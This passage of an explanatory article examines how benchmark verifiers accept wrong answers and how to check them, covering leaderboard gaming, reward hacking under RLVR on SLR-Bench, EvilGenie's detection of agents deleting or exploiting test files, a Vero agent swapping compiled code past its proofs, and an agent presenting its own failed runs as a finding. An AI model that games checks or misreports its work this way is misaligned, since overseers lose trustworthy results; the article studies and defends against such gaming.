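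Someone who can submit answers repeatedly to a held-out set can learn about its correct answers from the scores alone. For example, a participant who knows nothing about the subject of a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions could submit 100 random answer sheets, reverse every sheet that scores below 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote over the sheets. The final sheet would score about 60% because each earlier score reveals a little about the correct answers, but the participant would still be expected to score 50% on new questions.

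In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. A program controls access to the held-out data and compares a model's result on that data with its result on the training data. If the two are close, the program returns the training result, which the researcher could already calculate. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The researcher can therefore test many more models before the held-out results become unreliable.

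The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in the same year for public leaderboards, is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a starting score of 50% and a step of 5 points, a random sheet in the example would have less than one chance in a thousand of producing a new reported score, so the reported scores would provide almost no information for the majority vote.

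Both methods keep the reported score close to the score the system would get on fresh tasks of the same kind. But the verifier still assigns that score, so its false positives are included. If a system has learned to pass by using the word "Certainly", its score would be an accurate and stable measure of how often that word passes.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

Luck also raises the top score on a leaderboard. Suppose 27 equally good versions of a model take a test of 500 tasks, and each would score 75% in the long run. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If the scores vary independently, the best one will be about 79% on average. Real versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so the excess over 75% would usually be smaller. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this excess the winner's curse and calculates that halving it takes about four times as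 many tasks. It advises developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the expected excess.

In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the leaderboard ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of their models there and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Companies also received different amounts of data from the site, and training on even limited extra data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. Such training improves answers to the kind of question Arena users ask, but the study concludes that the gains reflect overfitting rather than general quality.

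A developer can even raise a model's rank without changing the model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested the effect of entering ten copies of whichever other model helps a given model most. This type of ranking depends on which models are compared with each other, so the copies can change it even though checking each vote would reveal nothing wrong. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

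### Checking old answers with another verifier

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a developer cannot identify false positives from a training run's questions, answers and verdicts alone, even if the record is complete, it includes the model's internal probabilities, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The record would be the same whether an accepted answer was right or wrong. A monitor therefore needs some outside knowledge of what counts as correct, which makes it a second verifier.

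Adding an independent verifier can be simple. In the experiment where a fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from the oracle's at about step 450, the researchers had GPT-4o re-check answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o reward fell steeply towards the end, while the training reward showed no sign of the drop. With the rule-based verifier, the two rewards stayed close together.

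In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) made an independent verifier by slightly changing the original one. They used SLR-Bench, which has 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model must write a short rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The original verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the given directions. It therefore also accepts an answer that contains no rule, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

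The new verifier renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other attributes, then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called "train 0" any more. An answer that passes only before the renaming counts as a shortcut.

New puzzles would not have exposed these shortcuts, because the model could write a new list for each puzzle. The renaming exposes them because it happens after the model has answered.

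GPT-5 Nano gave shortcut answers to 368 of the 1,000 puzzles, including 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 Mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Some shortcut answers were lists disguised as rules, for example that a train goes east if it has any of several individually named cars. The eight models that Helff and colleagues believe had no RLVR training gave no shortcut answers.

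An experiment tested whether the verifier causes this behaviour by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in which verifier supplied the reward. Both runs lasted about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. Under the original verifier, the training reward and the reward after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the training reward kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by step 500. Under the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one small model and one type of puzzle, but it is a clean comparison because the same training produced shortcuts only under the original verifier.

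RLVR does not always lead to shortcuts, though. The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which extends the study, covers 56 model configurations, and 30 of them have no shortcuts. One of these is Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks second for genuine accuracy. The renaming verifier is not fully sound either. A model could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one's particular combination of colours and shapes, and that list would pass the renaming verifier.

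The same idea works outside logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. After a model had trained against it, the researchers rephrased the answers without changing their meaning, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. That part of the gain must have come from the wording.

### Held-out tests, judge models and file monitoring

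For programming tasks, developers often hide some of the test cases from the system and run them afterwards. These "held-out tests" cover the same tasks as before, so they check the verifier and not memorisation. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with two others on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest programming. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a testing script and most of the test cases, all of which it could read and edit. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten. They also had judge models read the submitted code and recorded any change to the test files. A person reviewed the flagged cases.

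| Method | Errors against human review |
|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Of 14 submissions that failed only the hidden tests, 7 were reward hacks, 3 were rough heuristics and 4 were honest mistakes |
| Judge model (GPT-5) | On clearly stated problems, 1 false alarm and no known misses |
| Monitoring of test files | Flagged Gemini's deletion of the test script in cases where its solution was correct |

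Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases Claude Code wrote a heuristic that passed every test, including the hidden ones, but wasn't a general solution. The hidden tests came from the same badly distributed collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps in coverage. File monitoring can miss an agent that writes the expected outputs into its program, because the agent doesn't have to touch the test files.

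The judge model did well partly because the conditions were easy. Contest solutions are short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges did worse on SWE-bench's larger programs in another study. Apart from some spot checks, they also reviewed only submissions that at least one method had flagged, so a hack that all three methods missed would probably not appear in the figures. Their figures still support using a judge to detect hacks, with held-out tests as a filter that takes little compute.

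The reported rate of reward hacking can vary considerably with the detection method. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks that invite reward hacking, where held-out tests gave a rate of 5% and a classifier gave 14%.

### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

Many people who accept that scores are inflated still trust rankings. Hardt, who co-invented the Ladder, makes the best case for this in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A model's accuracy often changes a lot from one dataset to another, even a similar one. But the order of the models tends to stay the same, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

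The most striking evidence comes from *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset built to match ImageNet in size and differ from it in most other ways. The main model designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on the new data, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. The size of each improvement over earlier designs also correlated strongly between the two datasets.

The formula S = FPR + J × p implies that scores rank systems correctly if every system has the same FPR and the same positive J. Image classifiers come close to meeting this condition because they can only choose a label from a fixed list, and the verifier compares that label with the key, so they have hardly any way to trick it.

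SLR-Bench shows what happens when systems differ in how much they exploit the verifier. Adding a model's shortcut answers to its genuine ones gives the score it would have had under the original verifier:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Score, original verifier | Rank | Score after renaming | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini (high) | 87.8% | 1 | 79.5% | 3 |
| GPT-5 Nano (medium) | 83.8% | 2 | 47.0% | 32 |
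| GPT-5 Nano (high) | 83.5% | 3 | 51.0% | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 4 | 81.8% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 5 | 80.8% | 2 |

Under the original verifier, GPT-5 Nano would have ranked above GPT-5, although it solved little more than half as many puzzles. On the hardest 250 puzzles, that verifier accepted about 76% of Nano's wrong answers and less than 1% of GPT-5's. It would also have exaggerated the gain from raising Nano's reasoning effort from low to medium. Nano's score would have risen by 39 points, from 44.8% to 83.8%, but its true accuracy rose by only 9 points.

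Cheating doesn't always change how models rank. When Zeng and colleagues told three models to pass the original Terminal-Bench tasks without doing the work, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 43.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 69.9%. The order was the same for honest attempts, with success rates of 80.7%, 90.5% and 93.1%. If the strongest model is also the best at cheating, cheating exaggerates its lead but doesn't change its rank. On SLR-Bench, a weak model cheated most, so the ranking was wrong.

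Hardt doesn't claim that rankings of language models are as stable as those of image classifiers, because language model developers choose their own training data and a weaker model may have prepared better for the test. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieves a similar effect without a set of training examples. GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, ranked models quite differently at first, but the rankings agreed much better once every model had received the same preparation. This corrects for unequal practice but would not correct a faulty verifier, and if the preparation rewarded passing that verifier, it could teach every model to exploit the same flaw.

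Even if contaminated benchmarks rank models correctly, they can misstate how fast the models are improving. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely affected the ranking of models, which correlated at 0.998 with the original. But it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

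### When two verifiers are not independent

A second verifier adds little if it accepts the same wrong answers as the original. Suppose each of two verifiers accepts 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, 1% of wrong answers pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5% pass both.

That is the average correlation between the nine judge models in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges came from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the people, then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

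effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of 0.391 between them, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

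Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On those items, a judge's "error" may be a reasonable reading that other judges share, so the correlation could be lower for answers that are plainly right or wrong. However, the panel also had only about two effective votes when choosing the better of two responses, a task on which it was much more accurate.

Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi mention another study in which a method that models the shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks. It is unclear from these two results how much better ways of combining votes can help, but adding a different kind of verifier seems safer than adding a tenth judge.

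Programs can also share errors. UTBoost's audit of SWE-bench found a faulty parser that misread test results, and even a much larger test suite would have had the same problem with that parser. Two answer matchers that rely on the same wrong answer key will make the same error, even if their code is different.

Training can also create errors that carry over from one verifier to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled a separate "gold" judge used as a reference. The models reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. The gold judge had supplied no rewards, so it was independent by the usual definition, but it was also a language model and was vulnerable to the same answers.

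## Proof checkers: soundness established by mathematics

People can trust a proof checker without sampling its verdicts because it applies a fixed set of logical rules, and anyone can inspect both the rules and the program that applies them.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper explaining it. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The certification didn't depend on how often the AI system had been right before, or on anyone having understood the proof.

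### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof is an expression of that type, called a proof term. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel works out the type of every part of a term by the rules of the logic. It accepts the proof if the type of the whole term matches the statement.

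People and AI systems mostly use commands called tactics to search for these terms instead of writing them out in full. The software behind the tactics is large and can contain bugs, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust it, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces.

Pointless steps don't invalidate a proof either. Nielsen, a critic of the Riemann proof, found that it uses a geometric condition that the library defines as "true", and concluded that the library proves nothing. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, spent 52 hours compiling the library and confirmed that the condition is there, but shows with a small example that Nielsen's conclusion doesn't follow. If a certificate consists of a proof of "true" and a proof that 5 = 2 + 3, it still proves that 5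 = 2 + 3, even though the first part is empty.

### Why people trust the kernel

A kernel has to be sound in the worst case, so good benchmark scores would be little evidence of its soundness. But a kernel is still a program and can have bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 added kernel features for speed, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

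Carneiro lists three safeguards, which are testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing is the weakest against soundness bugs, which are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. Reimplementation helps because two separately written kernels are unlikely to contain the same bug, though a flaw in Lean's logic would affect both.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief surge in 2026 of bugs found with AI's help in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that AI agents might exploit such bugs instead of writing real proofs, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked. Breitner then wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The soundness proof assumes only that standard set theory is sound.

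For the Riemann proof, the community exported the finished terms to a data file, so the checkers didn't have to run any of Alpöge's code. Sutherland (2026) lists the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Con-leche accepted the whole file in just over three minutes, and nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. This kind of incompleteness is inconvenient, but it can't cause a checker to accept a false proof.

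### Three separate questions

The kernel's verdict answers only the first of three questions about a result:

1. Does the proof establish the formal statement?
2. Does the formal statement say what its author meant?
3. Does the harness report the kernel's verdict faithfully?

For the Riemann hypothesis, the second question was manageable because Mathlib's statement is a single line that experts had already examined. Under this statement, every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Benchmarks may contain thousands of statements, and few of them get such attention.

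A statement can be so badly wrong that anyone can prove it:

```
theorem broken (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : x = 100
```

This theorem says that if an integer x is both below 0 and above 0, then x is 100. The proof combines the two assumptions to get 0 < 0. That is false, and in Lean's logic, as in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, including x = 100. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. No integer satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem has no counterexample.

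The same thing happened in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. One olympiad problem concerns an endless string of letters whose shortest repeating period is N. An early formal version defined "shortest" to mean that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and Lean's definition counts 0 as a period because shifting a string by 0 places never changes it. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a model used the contradiction to prove the formal statement without doing any combinatorics.

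### The audit of five formal benchmarks

This example comes from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which audited five Lean benchmarks across 13 published versions. The audit tools looked for risky patterns, such as a division, and then tried to prove that the risk could not arise, for example because the divisor is never zero. They reported a finding when the proof attempt failed.

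The audit produced 4,833 findings. The tools certified 398 of these as defects mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample or deriving a contradiction from the assumptions. The rest are warnings. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark, ProverBench, by hand and judged 42 to be real issues.

Neither total is an error rate for formal benchmarks. The 13 versions overlap heavily, and seven of them are versions of the same benchmark, miniF2F. Half of the certified defects (199) are axioms in ProverBench, which are facts stated in the files without proof. In the largest benchmark, FormalMath, the 141 certified defects affect at most 2.5% of the 5,560 problems, though the tools can't detect every kind of error.

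Some defects raise scores and others lower them:

| Defect | Example | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | The repeating string in CombiBench | Inflates: anyone can prove the statement |
| Part of the task missing | An olympiad problem asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality, but the formal version asks only for the inequality | Inflates: less to prove |
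| Added axioms | ProverBench files assert facts that a solver could cite | Inflates, unless the harness rejects such proofs |
| Missing assumption | 997 points should have at least 1,991 different midpoints, but the formal version lets all the points coincide | Deflates: the statement is false |
| Wrong kind of number | A FormalMath problem uses natural numbers where subtraction can give a negative result | Deflates: the statement is false |

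In the last example, the task is to show that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, because b = a + 2 always works. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 9 − 12 as 0. With b = 3, the second formula then gives 5 instead of 2. No other b gives 2, but the first formula gives 2 when a = 1, so the formal statement is false and no model can prove it.

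Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the deflation on 20 problems with certified defects. Two small provers solved none of the original versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. The opposite happened on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, where correcting statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. Both effects can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are right.

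Deciding what a statement should mean still takes human judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the translation errors in a labelled test set, but 70% of the errors it reported were not real. The researchers also seem to have made a mistake. They call finite dimension essential to a textbook theorem about linear maps and count its absence from the formal version as a defect, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts.

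Automatic translation makes the problem worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates models' answers into Lean statements and then tries to prove them. Wrong answers made up 15.5% of those it accepted. Kernel errors are very unlikely to explain this, so nearly all of these mistakes probably arose in translation.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

The third question, about the harness, matters because a harness can report success when the kernel has checked nothing. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic could leave a placeholder in an unfinished proof without logging an error. If a certain other error then occurred, Lean dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel and reported no problem. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

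*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verified software, has several protections against such failures. It is built from 43 real software projects with 2,705 formal specifications. In the main version of the task, an agent must write a project's code and prove in Lean that the code meets every specification. The harness copies only the sections the agent is allowed to edit into a fresh project, so changes to the specifications have no effect. It then lists the axioms behind each proof and allows only Lean's three standard ones, plus any that the benchmark's curators have approved.

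The axiom check rejected 368 results. Most of them used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check it. The claims were often true, so this rule makes the verifier less complete. The rule still seems worthwhile, because bugs in the compiler have let people "prove" false statements this way.

One agent found a gap that neither protection covered. Its task was to write a program for finding shortest paths and prove it correct. Lean allows a definition that amounts to "the correct answer, whatever it is", even one that gives no way to compute that answer. The agent proved its theorems about such a definition and instructed the compiler to run an ordinary path-finding algorithm in its place. The kernel correctly accepted the proofs, but they did not apply to the program that would run. Tests on 20,440 graphs found no difference from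 the reference program, so testing would not have exposed the substitution. The harness now rejects any submission that swaps code in this way.

### Proving that a task is defective

An agent that fails to prove a specification may be too weak, or the specification may be wrong. *Vero* lets an agent show that the task is at fault by submitting a machine-checked proof of one of three claims:

- The reference code supplied with the task violates the specifications.
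- No possible code satisfies a particular specification.
- Each specification in a group can be satisfied separately, but no code satisfies all of them.

While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used this mechanism to find 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, as well as six groups of specifications that contradicted each other. They checked each case by hand and repaired them all before the final evaluation.

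One contradiction concerned Base64, a common way of writing data as text, in which "=" serves as padding. One specification required the program to recognise "=", which has character code 61, but another required it to reject every character with a code between 57 and 65. Human reviewers had missed this conflict. The agent's proof relied only on the fact that 61 lies between 57 and 65.

Two agents did most of the searching. One found 33 of the 38 defects and the other 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently, this overlap would imply about 40 detectable defects in total (33 × 30 / 25), so only about two would remain. But similar models tend to find the same easy cases, so the true total is probably higher.

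When a specification is proved wrong, the repair can also be wrong. For four specifications about counting bits, the first attempted repair was false, and the second agent caught this in its audit. Ye and colleagues then proved that the reference code satisfies the corrected versions, which is stronger evidence than failing to find another counterexample.

This mechanism also cannot detect a specification that requires too little. One project finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs, using an efficient but intricate algorithm. Three of the four agent configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that this program met all 19 specifications. For 20 workers and 20 jobs, it would have to consider more than two quintillion assignments. The program is useless in practice but still correct by the specifications, because they set no requirement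 for speed.

### What carries over to other verifiers

Most verifiers can't be proved sound, but their designers can still follow Lean in keeping the part that must be trusted small. In Lean, any amount of unreliable software can be used to search for a proof because a much simpler program checks the result. The same division works wherever an answer can come with evidence that is easy to check, such as a counterexample to a claimed theorem. SWE-bench's verdicts, by contrast, depend on a whole software project, its test framework and a parser for the logs, and a fault in any of them can change the score.

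Lean's checkers can also be isolated from the system under test, because they read an exported proof as data. A test suite can't be isolated as completely, because it has to run the submitted code. Even so, isolating the verifier made attacks on Terminal-Bench much less successful.

An explicit specification helps even if it isn't written in a formal language, because people can check it for contradictions and missing requirements before any system attempts the task. Designers could also give agents an official way to show that a task is impossible. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident might then have reported their impossible tasks instead of looking for a way around the verifier, but *Vero* did not test whether such an option reduces cheating.

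Lean's guarantee extends only to tasks where someone can formally define a correct answer. These tasks include much of mathematics and a growing amount of software, but nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice or a fair summary of a book.

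## Comparison with results outside the benchmark

Few benchmarks come with a proof that their verifier is sound, but the systems they rank are also run on other benchmarks, applied to open problems and used for paid work. If their results in all these settings improve together, a flaw in one verifier is unlikely to explain the gain on its benchmark. METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.6 Sol after cheating had made METR's own estimate unreliable.

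Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strong this argument is. Suppose someone thinks a new system is 50% likely to be really better. Suppose also that a better system scores higher on any given benchmark with probability 0.9, and that a system that is no better does so with probability 0.3 because of a fault in the benchmark. One gain raises the estimate to 75%. Gains on three benchmarks with unrelated faults raise it to 96%, because the chance that all three faults raise the score of a system that is no better is only 2.7%.

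The faults may be related, though. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared fault lifts all three scores, such as a trick learned in training that fools every test suite, three gains raise the estimate only to 85%. A result that people confirmed in a very different way is therefore better evidence than a gain on another benchmark of the same kind.

### FrontierMath and the open problems

The case for trusting score gains is strongest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program. The program has 30 seconds to return the answer, which is often a whole number or a formula. The score depends only on whether that answer is correct.

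When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 problems private and normally scores models only on those, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 out of 41.

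AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in the same period. Adamczewski and Bloom list several in *FrontierMath Erdős*. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On July 19, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. On August 1, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities followed in November.

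No model could have copied these results from an answer key, because there wasn't one. The Jacobian counterexample is also easy to check. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. A map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same point refutes the conjecture, and computer algebra software can confirm both properties. Knowing how to fool FrontierMath's verifier would not have helped a model produce these results.

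Leaked solutions are a more serious worry for FrontierMath itself, because OpenAI funded it and has access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. The difference is not statistically significant, but memorised solutions would have pushed it the other way.

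With announced solutions, unlike benchmarks, nobody knows how many problems the systems tried. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao adds that developers often leave out the cost and the amount of human help, and that part of a solution may already have been in the literature.

To get a proper success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems up to $300 per problem and accepted only proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

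The model that solved nearly all of Tier 4 therefore solved almost none of these problems. This is no reason to distrust either verifier, because the two sets of problems differ. Whoever wrote a Tier 4 problem already knows the answer, whereas the 68 Erdős problems were still open after AI systems had solved several others. A score of 97.6% is strong evidence that a model can solve very hard problems with known answers, but much weaker evidence that it can solve problems nobody has solved.

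### Rising scores with errors in the problems

FrontierMath's scores tracked a real improvement even though many of its problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7.

Before that revision, scores had already risen well above 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in a single run, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. Comparing this trend with progress on open problems would have shown good agreement but revealed nothing about the errors, because a better model's score also rises under many unsound verifiers. Epoch AI found the errors by reviewing the benchmark's problems.

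The repairs also make the first and last scores hard to compare. A score of about 5% on 48 problems means two or three correct answers. Even if the best model at launch would have solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 15 out of 41, or 37%, on the new version. The repairs therefore leave at least 60 points of the gain unexplained, and better models are the obvious explanation for most of it.

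The near-perfect score itself, apart from the trend, is some evidence that the repaired key is mostly correct. If an answer is hard to guess and the model has never seen the key, its answer will normally match only if both are right or both contain the same mistake. The model matched the key on 40 of 41 problems, so few errors are likely to remain in the key, at least among the problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have.

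### Maintainers review patches that passed

In software, METR compared a verifier's decisions with people's judgments of the same answers. It recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that four Claude models and GPT-5 had written for 95 tasks, and 265 of them had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

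The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project and, if not, gave their main reason. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had originally merged, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still on average 24 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

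Scores based on the maintainers' decisions also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstate how many patches are ready to merge, but only weak evidence that they overstate the rate of progress.

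The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help explain individual gains. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of passing patches rose from 30 to 51. Maintainers accepted many more passing patches, but they also rejected more because the code didn't properly fix the bug. The gain therefore came from both a better model and more faulty patches passing the tests.

Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose only from 60 to 63, although the code quality improved. A better system can therefore score almost the same if the verifier doesn't measure what improved.

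METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better prompts might fix many of the style problems. In an earlier comparison, METR's staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the newer study, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

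### Epoch AI's own work

A verifier may also be accurate on its own tasks but provide little evidence of how well a model does the work people want done. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, including graphic design and short research articles. People graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would have meant that a model could take over the task.

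Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, both averaging 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of these tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. That report could easily have passed an automatic check that its figures matched the data.

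*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But on the hand-graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees.

Two models can tie on an index but have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the scores of the two models' predecessors. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. But GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. If the newer models have similar profiles, Astra's strength in mathematics would raise its index score without helping much with graphics or research articles.

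Chance could also account for part of the gap. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, an average difference of 17 points on 11 tasks has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 34 points.

On paid freelance projects, AI systems started from a much lower level but are improving quickly. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work with a professional's work on the same project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The newer agents also had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Scaffolding can affect scores a great deal. Model scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded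 its scaffolding, environments and token limits in February 2026.

### Finding the cause of a gap

When benchmark scores are much better than outside results, the verifier may have accepted wrong answers. But the benchmark's tasks may also be narrower than the outside work, or the people judging that work may apply standards that the task never stated. Each explanation suggests a different test:

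| Possible cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | A patch passes but doesn't fix the bug | Re-grade passing answers against the task as written |
| Narrow tasks | The benchmark contains only small repairs | Have the same people grade answers to benchmark tasks and to broader ones |
| Unstated standards | A patch works but ignores the project's style | Add the standards to the instructions and run the model again |

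All three probably affect SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's tasks as mainly simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers wrote the original bug reports for each other, often during long discussions, so a report may leave out what everyone involved already knew.

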